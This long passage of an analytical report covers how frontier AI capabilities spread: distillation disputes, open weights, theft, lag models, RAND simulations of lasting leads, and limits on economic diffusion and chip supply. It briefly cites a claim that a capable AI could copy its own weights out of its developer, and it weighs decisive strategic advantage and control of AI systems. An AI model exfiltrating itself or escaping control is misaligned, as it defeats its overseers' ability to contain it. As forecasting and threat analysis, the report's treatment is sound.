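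The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

China's Commerce Ministry answered instead, calling the September advisory groundless and saying that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July the Chinese government had also accused American companies of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

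Distillation is common, as both the ministry and Anthropic say, but that doesn't answer the charge that the companies used fake accounts to get around a ban. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Outside confirmation would help, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the episode to argue for tighter limits on chip exports.

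Even if every allegation is true, the counts don't measure how much the data improved the models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 through distillation, researchers objected that there was no evidence and pointed to the model's technical innovations. A developer can combine distillation and original work in one model. To separate their effects, someone would have to train the same model without the disputed data.

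A leading developer can limit distillation by keeping its best model private, but then it gives up the revenue from selling access to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one distillation case the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

### Released weights

Another developer with enough hardware can start using published weights the day it downloads them. The original developer can't recall the copies or control what people do with them. According to AI Frontiers, users made "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama models soon after each release.

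A developer that has the weights of another developer's model can use them as the starting point for its own, as DeepSeek did with Qwen2.5. It can also train its own model on the outputs of the original, and nobody can revoke its access. The weights don't include the training data or the experience of making the model, so the developer may still struggle to build the next model.

Open releases mostly help followers keep up with one another, because the leading companies don't release their best models. The leaders can also study whatever the followers release. Open releases also depend on decisions that companies often reverse. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after R1 came out, whereas Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

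### Theft

Stolen weights would be useful immediately, though the follower would need chips to run many copies, and the model would become outdated as the leader improved. The training recipe would take longer to become useful, but it would help with every later model. At the newest estimate of efficiency growth, the recipe would give a follower whose methods were a year out of date about 2.5 times as much effective compute.

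The training recipe is most useful to a follower with plenty of chips. If the leader's training run took three months, a follower using a tenth of the compute would need 30 months to repeat it. The model's weights would be more useful to a small developer, or to a government that wanted the capability immediately.

In April and September, American officials warned mainly about distillation. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China might be able to steal its weights as well as its recipe, though they consider theft of the recipe more likely. AI Frontiers adds that a sufficiently capable AI could copy its own weights out of the company. Both are judgements about future systems, so they are weak evidence of how much theft has contributed to today's models.

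### Which routes explain today's lag

A rough calculation helps to rank the routes. Suppose that a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute, that its compute grows just as fast, and that it learns new methods at the same time. Its lag would then be:

lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 12.5-fold and a follower lags the leader by about 11 months. Epoch AI measured a lag of four months for open models in early 2026, and in US government tests some Chinese models were as far as eight months behind. The last two columns show how much extra help a follower would need to match these shorter lags.

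| Yearly efficiency gain | Lag without extra help | Extra help needed for a 4-month lag | Extra help needed for an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 11 months | 4.3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 2.7-fold | None |

Shared methods, and the falling costs that come with them, probably explain more of the spread of capabilities between developers than any other factor. A follower that learned no new methods would fall further behind every year, because its disadvantage in effective compute would grow at least 2.5-fold annually. Methods spread through papers, products and staff moves, but nobody has separated the effects of these three channels.

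Distillation is probably the second most important way capabilities reach Chinese and open-weight developers. The extra help in the table roughly matches Epoch AI's guess of "several-fold". Epoch AI asks what helps followers more than leaders, and because shared methods help both, it considers distillation the most convincing explanation.

Released weights come third, since they spread progress among followers but rarely contain the leader's latest work. Independent discovery is fourth, mainly because it is hard to tell apart from copying something a rival has just shown to be possible. Theft is last because there is little public evidence that it explains any current model, though secret theft could be more important than that evidence suggests.

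Only the low ranking of released weights seems fairly safe. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and the real lag is eight months, distillation isn't needed to explain the lag. Distillation may also make the lag look shorter than it is, because distilled models tend to do better on familiar tests than on other work. The ranking doesn't apply to the leading American companies. They have far more compute than most of their Chinese competitors, so shared methods may be enough to keep them within a couple of months of one another.

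## Whether the gap would close quickly after the first AGI

A rival can stay within two months of the leader fairly easily while people still do most of the research. Once the leader's AI can invent better methods by itself, a two-month lead may mean a much larger gap in capabilities. Followers' ability to keep up would then depend mainly on whether they could still learn the leader's methods and how many chips they had to use them.

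### Why followers might stay close

If a company built the first Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) two months ahead of its nearest rival, the rival's own AI would be nearly as good and would already be doing much of the rival's research. Once the rival learned or guessed that the leader had succeeded, it could safely spend more on the same approach. It could also learn some of the details from the leader's products, from staff who changed companies, or through theft. To pull far ahead, the leader would need the last step, from almost a SAR to a SAR, to speed up its research enormously, and would have to use that advantage before the rival took the same step.

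Faster research could even shorten a follower's lag. At recent growth rates (fivefold a year for training compute and 2.5-fold for efficiency), a follower with the leader's methods but a tenth of its chips would be about 11 months behind. Now suppose AI makes efficiency improve ten times as fast, while the supply of chips grows as before:

lag = ln 10 / (ln 5 + 10 × ln 2.5) ≈ 0.21 years

The lag falls to about two and a half months, because the better algorithms that make up for the missing chips arrive sooner. In practice it might not fall that far, since a large training run can take three months. The calculation also holds only if the follower gets each new method as soon as the leader does, so it doesn't apply if the leader's AI invents the methods and the leader keeps them secret.

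Anthony Aguirre argues that rivals will also get AGI unless the first party to build it stops them. In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, he pointed out that some developers wanted it to spread. Mark Zuckerberg had said that Meta would build AGI and "open source" it, and representatives of DeepSeek had announced a similar intention. Only one developer would have to do this for everyone else to get the weights. Such statements are weak evidence, though, because companies often change their minds about open releases, and a government might not allow an open release of AGI.

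A longer-term argument is that once somebody has built AGI, others will eventually be able to build it too. AI techniques are usually easy to copy once someone has found them, there are competent engineers all over the world, and computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose the first AGI costs $10 billion to train. If efficiency and chip prices keep improving at recent rates, training an equally capable system would cost about $52 million after four years and less than $4 million after six. By then, many organisations could afford to train their own without stealing anything.

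This is a good argument that nobody could keep AGI exclusive forever just by being first. But six years is not quick, and the leader would have moved far beyond its first AGI by then. The argument also holds only if ordinary buyers can still get chips at falling prices and nobody uses the first AGI to stop the others.

### The same lag, a larger gap

People who expect rapid spread and people who expect the leader to pull away can both be right, because the time lag between the leader and its followers can be short while the capability gap grows. Measuring capability in months of progress at the pace before AI sped up research makes the lag and the gap easier to compare.

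Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader's research becomes ten times as fast. Over the next three months the leader makes 30 months of old-pace progress, while the follower only reaches the point where the leader's acceleration began. If the follower then speeds up tenfold too, it stays exactly three months behind, but the gap in ability is now ten times as large:

capability gap = lag × pace of progress

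Thirty months is roughly the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table shows where the two developers would be a year after the leader speeds up, if the leader starts at zero and the follower at −3. The lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level.

| What happens | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 12 | 9 | 3 months | 3 months |
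| Both double their pace, three months apart | 24 | 18 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Both speed up tenfold, three months apart | 120 | 90 | 30 months | 3 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 24 | 9 | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| Leader speeds up tenfold; follower speeds up fivefold three months later | 120 | 45 | 75 months | 7.5 months |

When only the leader doubles its pace, the 7.5-month lag understates how far behind the follower is. At its own pace, the follower would need another 15 months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader would have moved on by then.

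Copying would limit how far behind a follower could fall. Suppose that only the leader speeds up, but every month the follower copies a tenth of whatever gap remains, in addition to doing its own research at the old pace. The gap would eventually settle at:

gap = (leader's pace − 1) / 0.1

If the leader went twice as fast as before, the gap would settle at 10 months of old-pace progress and the lag at 5 months. If the leader went ten times as fast, the gap would be 90 months but the lag only 9. At any speed, the lag would stay under ten months. The share of the gap that the follower copies, a tenth, is an invented figure, and a follower might not manage to copy the same share of a much larger gap. Still, the calculation shows how a follower could reach each level within a year of the leader and remain far behind in capability.

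In the comments on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...*, a critic of *AI 2027* asked why an AI that is terrifying inside a company in early 2028 would not be worth mentioning in 2029, when anybody might be able to download an equally capable one. Someone from the *AI 2027* side replied that a year's lag during an intelligence explosion "is so long that it means irrelevance". They argued that by then an army of superintelligences would be working for the leader and its government, and could probably catch any terrorists who used the older model to build a bioweapon.

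The reply is convincing about competition but less so about danger. If progress were ten times faster, a one-year lag would equal ten years of progress at the old pace. But a model's ability to help design a virus doesn't shrink when a better model appears, so safety would depend on the leader having built good defences, deployed them widely and kept control of the AIs that run them. The *AI 2027* side also said it was not confident about this.

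### Why the leader might pull away

In the table, the lag grows only in cases where the leader speeds up more than its followers. METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 at Anthropic but only 1.4 with other developers' models included, which may be an early sign of this. But Anthropic may just have been late to a speed-up that OpenAI had already been through, in which case the difference doesn't show who would benefit most from automated research.

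A better reason to expect a growing lead is that AGI would make chips more important. Today, a developer with few chips can still hire excellent researchers, but after AGI, chips would supply most of the research labour as well as the experiments. Take Cotra's assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally, and a follower with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of its chips:

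follower's research pace today = √(1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32 of the leader's

follower's research pace after AGI = √(0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1 of the leader's

The follower's pace falls from about a third of the leader's to a tenth, even if its AI is just as good. This matters most for Chinese and open-weight developers. It is a much weaker reason to expect one leading American company to get far ahead of another, because their chip supplies are more similar.

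A rival with much less compute than the leader could close the gap by stealing the leader's model, but only briefly. Suppose the leader needs four months to develop its next model, and the rival steals the present one on the day the leader finishes it. If the rival has a fifth of the leader's compute and compute determines the pace, it needs 20 months to develop the next model and finishes 16 months after the leader.

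The leader might also be able to buy more chips. Its software would be better than anyone else's, so it could earn more from each chip and outbid other customers. Chip prices might then rise instead of falling, which would undermine the cat-out-of-the-bag argument. But long-term contracts already cover many chips, and lenders would have to believe that the company had AGI before they financed the purchases. If several companies reached AGI within a few months of one another, they would also bid against each other.

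A company with a SAR would have to decide whether to sell access to it. Serving customers would take chips away from research, and rivals might train on the answers customers receive. If the company kept the SAR to itself, rivals couldn't distil it, and the gap would look small on public benchmarks while the real gap grew.

Keeping a model private has not protected a lead for long so far. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, but that same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking. OpenAI probably relied on its own research and didn't need access to Anthropic's model. Withholding a model seems likely to hurt the leader's closest rivals much less than it hurts followers that depend on distillation.

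Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that open models would fall much further behind because the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. The post that criticised *AI 2027* quotes this prediction and says it wasn't holding up well. That still looks right, since open models have stayed a few months behind without a clear trend. But keeping advances secret would have a much larger effect if AIs inside one company developed most new methods, so the fact that his prediction has failed so far is only modest evidence about what would happen after AGI.

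### RAND's leader-follower model

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AGI would become permanent. The model has two competing economies, a leader and a follower, and follows four gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have to run it on, and how much other capital they own. Leaving out the leader's temporary head start, the main equations are roughly:

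growth of technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

growth of deployment gap = c × technology gap − d × deployment gap − hardware penalty

growth of hardware gap = m × income gap − e × hardware gap

Better AI leads to more use of AI (c), and more use produces experience that improves the AI (b). Both raise income, which pays for more hardware (m). The penalty applies when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware advantage allows. The technology gap then grows only with the AI the leader can run. The other capital can adjust to higher productivity quickly or slowly.

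The most important number is a. If it is negative, followers copy faster than the leader can build on its own advantage. At −0.14, the technology gap would halve every five years if nothing else affected it. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, so a larger gap grows faster. At 0.5, the gap doubles every 1.4 years. Because Sytsma measures gaps in logarithms, doubling the gap squares the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's. A leader whose technology starts 1.65 times as good would be 2.7 times as good after 1.4 years and 7.4 times as good after 2.8.

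A lead can also grow when a is negative. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when b × c is greater than d times the size of a, because the leader learns from using its AI faster than the follower catches up. If hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI and earn even more. A shortage of chips therefore slows the leader at first but may later keep the follower out.

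Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying settings. The ranges in the table cover fast and slow capital adjustment.

| Length of head start | Gap closes | Gap grows, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 34–38% | 39–46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 16–21% | 58–62% |

A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly changed the chance that it would close. If this is right, a three-month lead could be about as likely to last as a two-year one. But a growing gap can still be modest. In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years.

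The percentages aren't probabilities that one country will dominate. Of the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive a. Sytsma drew this number evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of simulations had a self-reinforcing technology gap before they began. The upper limit comes from a chain of assumptions in which automated research makes software improve four times as fast, half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have copied what they can:

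0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The 1.4 is the recent yearly growth rate of software efficiency, in logarithms. The quarter is a guess at how much followers would fail to copy, which is the point in dispute. If they copied everything, this figure would be zero and this source of self-reinforcement would disappear.

The simulations are more useful for showing that an economy could pull away without an intelligence explosion, though only 82 of the 2,024 that reached a 100-fold gap did so without one. They also model countries over 20 years, and even with a positive a, reaching a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average. Two companies in the same city can hire each other's staff and rent chips from the same supplier, so a lead that lasts between countries might not last between companies. Sytsma also assumes that AGI works reliably and stays under control.

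### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most influential account of how a lead could become permanent. A project has what he calls a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma). Whether the first project gets one depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence compared with the lag between projects. If the change takes days, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects go through it together. If it takes months or years, either could happen.

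Bostrom looked at past technology races to judge how long a lead might be. The table shows the lag between countries' first successes in some Cold War races of the kind he considered.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
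| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

As with AI, these lags depend on what counts as matching the leader. The first American in space made only a suborbital flight, and the United States took ten months to match Yuri Gagarin's orbit. The Soviet bomb of 1953 used a more limited design than the American one, and a full equivalent took three years. These races also had few serious competitors, so the lag would probably be shorter in AI, where several rich companies compete and hire from one another.

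The closest AI rivals are now about two months apart, near the short end of this range. If research went ten times as fast, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at the old pace, which is less than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A country with GPT-5 couldn't have conquered one with GPT-4. At a hundred times the old pace, the same lead would equal almost 17 years of progress, and a decisive advantage would be much more plausible. An improvement that takes AI slightly past human level might also matter more in a conflict than an equal improvement below that level, so the comparison with GPT-4 and GPT-5 may understate the leader's advantage.

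Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, collected several replies. One was that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano noted that even then, the team would have a modest share of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change, especially a surprising one, could give a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

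The argument about size has weakened since then. A 10,000-fold increase on $1 billion is $10 trillion. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by August 2026, so it would need only about a 150-fold increase to reach that. Christiano's condition also seems more likely to hold, since he now expects very rapid progress very soon.

Another commenter replied that a project doesn't need to own most of the economy if it can control a small, important part of it, such as the world's armies. Christiano thought a government would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let the company take over. That is plausible if the government notices in time and doesn't already depend on the company's AI.

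Historical examples don't settle the matter. Commenters pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who defeated empires of millions with a few hundred Spaniards each. Others objected that the Spaniards owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AGI could find human allies too. A counterexample is the United States, which had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. One commenter thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities, but another pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

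In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats the possibility of such an advantage as a premise that needs a defence separate from the case for racing. Aguirre asks how the winner would stop everyone else. He thinks military force would mean war, cyberattacks would lead to war, and persuading every rival to give up is magical thinking. He also doubts that rivals would wait, since a nuclear-armed country that expected to lose everything might attack first.

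A decisive advantage therefore seems possible, but only if the speed-up is very large and the leader keeps its methods secret and has enough time before another country interferes. A two-month lead could still give the leader a large commercial or military advantage, though one well short of world domination.

### How governments could change the outcome

A government could slow or stop the spread of capabilities whichever side is right about the economics. It could order its companies to keep their best models and methods secret, which would end most distillation and make it harder for employees to take knowledge to a new employer. Theft would then become more valuable. When the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo whether China would steal the weights of a leading American model, he called it "quite plausible" because the two countries constantly hack each other. Secrecy would therefore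 probably hold back small developers more than it would a rival state.

Export controls restrict access to chips, which are harder to copy than knowledge. If they increased a follower's compute disadvantage from 10-fold to 20-fold, its lag would grow from about 11 months to about 14 at today's rates of progress, assuming it still learned the leader's methods. The effect on research could be much larger after AGI, when having fewer chips would also mean running fewer AI systems as researchers.

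Sytsma also simulated two policies that the follower could use to hold back the leader once the leader's income reaches five times its own. The broader one, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's hardware and slows its research. The narrower one, "ecosystem containment", discourages other countries from using the leader's AI. The table shows how often the strongest version of each policy prevented a 100-fold income gap in simulations that would otherwise have reached one.

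| Policy | Technology gap feeds itself | Technology gap does not feed itself |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. Delay is therefore harmful in this model, but the exact percentages depend on how effective Sytsma assumed each policy would be. A follower that is far behind may also be unable to restrict the leader's chip supply.

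A government could also take over the leading company. If it merged that company with its domestic rivals, their combined chips would extend the country's lead, and fewer independent developers would be left to catch up. If it shut the company down, foreign rivals would catch up unless they stopped too. A foreign government that couldn't keep pace could try to close the gap by sabotaging the leader's training runs or the factories that make its chips.

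A treaty's effect on the gap would depend on its terms. If only the leader stops, a follower three months behind catches up in three months at its previous pace. If everyone stops at once, the gap stays the same. If everyone may continue up to a fixed limit below superintelligence, followers eventually reach the limit and the gap closes.

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on course to make a SAR safe. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research. Slowing research matters because a limit on large training runs becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. If recent trends in efficiency and chip prices continued, a training run that cost $10 billion in 2028 would cost about $1,400 in 2040. Those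 trends probably won't last that long, but under a treaty that didn't restrict research, the number of developers to monitor would still grow every year.

### What to look for before AGI arrives

Some of the disagreement should become easier to judge before anyone builds AGI, because AI already speeds up research and companies already keep some models to themselves.

| Observation | Would favour rapid spread | Would favour a growing lead |
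|---|---|---|
| Pace at the leader's closest rivals | They speed up as much as the leader did, within a few months | The leader's pace keeps rising and theirs does not |
| Time to copy a new method | Rivals reproduce it within weeks, as Anthropic reportedly did with reasoning models | Rivals know what the leader's AI can do but can't reproduce it |
| Lag on private tests of long tasks | Stays the same or falls while the leader accelerates | Rises, even if scores on public tests stay close |
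| Time between finishing a model and releasing it | Stays at weeks or a few months | Grows, with the best models used only for the company's own research |
| Share of the world's AI chips | Several developers have similar amounts | One developer gets a rising share |
| Open-weight releases | Developers near the front keep publishing their best models | They stop, or governments stop them |

The first row would be the most informative. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon showed the same acceleration that METR estimated for Anthropic, faster research would evidently not be limited to one company. Outsiders can already roughly measure this acceleration from public models. The fourth row is much harder to check, since companies rarely announce when they finish training a model. A sudden drop in releases could mean that the leader had pulled ahead and stopped releasing its models, or merely that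 its latest model had failed a safety test.

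## From capable systems to widespread use

A capability can exist for years before it changes much outside the company that built it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), electric power, the best-known example, took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

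In that essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread in a similar way. They distinguish between invention, which produces a better model, innovation, which turns the model into a product, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the product and change how they work. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they don't use the word to mean unimportant.

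### What delays each step

Many models are too unreliable to make good products. Suppose an AI agent handles 70% of insurance claims correctly. If it always succeeds at the same kinds of claim, the insurer can give it those and leave the rest to its staff. But if its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check every claim. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, points out that the agent benchmarks his team looked at would give both kinds of agent the same score.

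Narayanan's team therefore measured reliability separately, including whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes and knows when it has failed. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan reported this in July, so the results exclude models released in the autumn.

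More practice doesn't always fix the problem quickly. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and better data, but that took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people.

Once a product works, its users have to reorganise their jobs around it. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes that third ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole job becomes only 1.43 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the figure would be 1.5.

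Liability and regulation cause further delays. Doctors who rely on a chatbot can still be sued for malpractice, and they remain subject to professional codes and rules on medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cite surveys in which 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Those figures are old by now, but the liability rules still apply. Physical tests can take even longer. Clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and even if an AI invented a drug in an afternoon, researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients recover.

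### Whether AGI could deploy itself

Narayanan and Kapoor still make their argument as AI improves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan gave the latest version in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will limit AI's effect on society more than its abilities will. In July Narayanan put the timescale at a couple of decades. He thinks much of the economic potential already exists in today's models, so no lab breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the delays as fixed, though, and ask, for example, whether computer simulations could speed up drug testing.

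One reply is that AGI, unlike earlier technologies, could install itself. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, has yet to hear a reason why AI can't do any particular thing a person can, including managing other AIs. If a job depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, a developer can pay people to record themselves doing it and train on the recordings. By definition, AGI could also do most of the office work of adoption, such as connecting itself to a company's old software, retraining the staff and filling in the regulator's forms. A new company could use AI in every office job from the start and have nothing to reorganise.

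This reply seems right about delays that come from unfinished work, such as testing and integration, but it is much less convincing when somebody has to give permission or wait for a physical result. Liability falls in between, because an insurer might cover an AI's mistakes once they became rare and predictable enough to price. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of "decades" is therefore easier to believe for medicine than for software or ordinary office work, at least after AGI arrives.

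### How much people use AI now

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). These figures can't be added because many people use both, and Gemini's count includes people who open it only once a month.

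AI's share of work is much smaller. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, above a typical forecast of 4%. He forecasts 12% by 2027. If tasks were all about the same length and AI halved the time those 5.7% took, it would have saved about 2.9% of working time. Even if workers used all the saved time productively, a gain of that size spread over the three years since ChatGPT came out would be hard to detect in GDP figures.

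Access also isn't the same as use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that diffusion is slow. But they note that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a better product quickly overcame what had seemed to be a slow-changing human habit. Their example is better evidence that access differs from use than that diffusion will take decades.

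Revenue is harder to inflate than user numbers, because customers have to pay. Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, more than most forecasters had expected by then. This revenue may come from a fairly narrow range of work. Cloutier and colleagues note that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annual revenue after the general release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025.

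AI's measured effects on employment are still small. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. Goldman Sachs also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than its earlier trend would predict.

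Layoff counts miss people companies never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a study that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicts, with AI as a possible cause. The pandemic disrupted so much that the earlier trend is a doubtful baseline, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

AI's effect on employment is hard to judge even within a single occupation. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor listed translators among the few workers who had suffered substantial job losses. In July 2026, Narayanan said that translators' employment had stayed roughly stable, although AI had been translating almost as well as people for nearly a decade.

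### American companies and Chinese models

Companies can adopt AI quickly when it fits into their existing systems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They found that the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model offered the same combination.

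IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes an investigation that covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

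A model several months behind the leader is evidently good enough to summarise a phone call. Other developers' progress can therefore spread AI to users even if none of them ever catches up. Revenue figures exclude some of this use, because Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing.

The committees worry mainly about dependence on Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, and some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, but it doesn't fix flaws in the model.

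Adopting a model takes effort even when its weights are free. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed developers and found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Respondents named the cost of computing and infrastructure (27%) and security, privacy or compliance (26%) as challenges more often than poor performance (17%).

### How many copies the chips can run

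Even if every employer wanted AGI, there might not be enough chips to run it. The number of AI workers that a fixed stock of chips can support is:

AI workers = chips × tokens per chip per day / tokens per human workday

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives the figures for GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which produced roughly 19 trillion tokens a day, or 40 million per chip. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday would therefore take 0.8 to 8 million tokens.

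By the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s and used roughly half of them to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's stock at about 20 million H100 equivalents. The last column below is for a hypothetical case in which all of those chips run only GPT-5.

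| Tokens per human workday | AI workers on OpenAI's 870,000 chips | AI workers on 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 4.4 million | 100 million |
| 2.5 million | 14 million | 320 million |
| 0.8 million | 44 million | 1 billion |

These worker estimates apply only to tasks that GPT-5 could do, and they are rough. Epoch AI's own interval for the 480,000 chips is 400,000 to about 300 million workers. Other estimates fall within the table's range of 5 to 50 workers per chip. Todd assumes about ten. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work, so one chip running all day would replace six eight-hour workdays.

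Milkweed estimates that there are roughly 1 billion human knowledge workers. By the table's middle estimate, AGI running on all the world's chips could replace about a third of those workers. The first AGI might also need far more computing per task than GPT-5 did. The supply of chips would limit AGI's use across the economy long before it limited the number of automated AI researchers, since even the table's lowest estimate is hundreds of times the 10,000 or so people who work at the leading AI companies.

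If the computing needed for each task fell tenfold, OpenAI's chips could support 140 million workers instead of 14 million. Employers' responses would vary by task. For example, if a person who earns $60 an hour needs 15 minutes to check the AI's work on a task that would have taken them an hour, the checking costs $15, compared with $60 for the person to do the task.

| Task | Person alone | AI plus checking | After a tenfold fall in AI's cost |
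|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (AI costs $5) | $60 | $20 | $15.50 |
| Hard (AI costs $200) | $60 | $215 | $35 |

The fall in cost makes AI worth using for the hard task but hardly matters for the routine one, where most of the expense is checking. Better reliability would help the routine task more than lower cost does.

A tenfold fall in price might not take long. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell 60-fold in 45 months, which works out to tenfold every 25 months. *AI 2027* assumed much faster gains. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using only 6% of the company's computing power.

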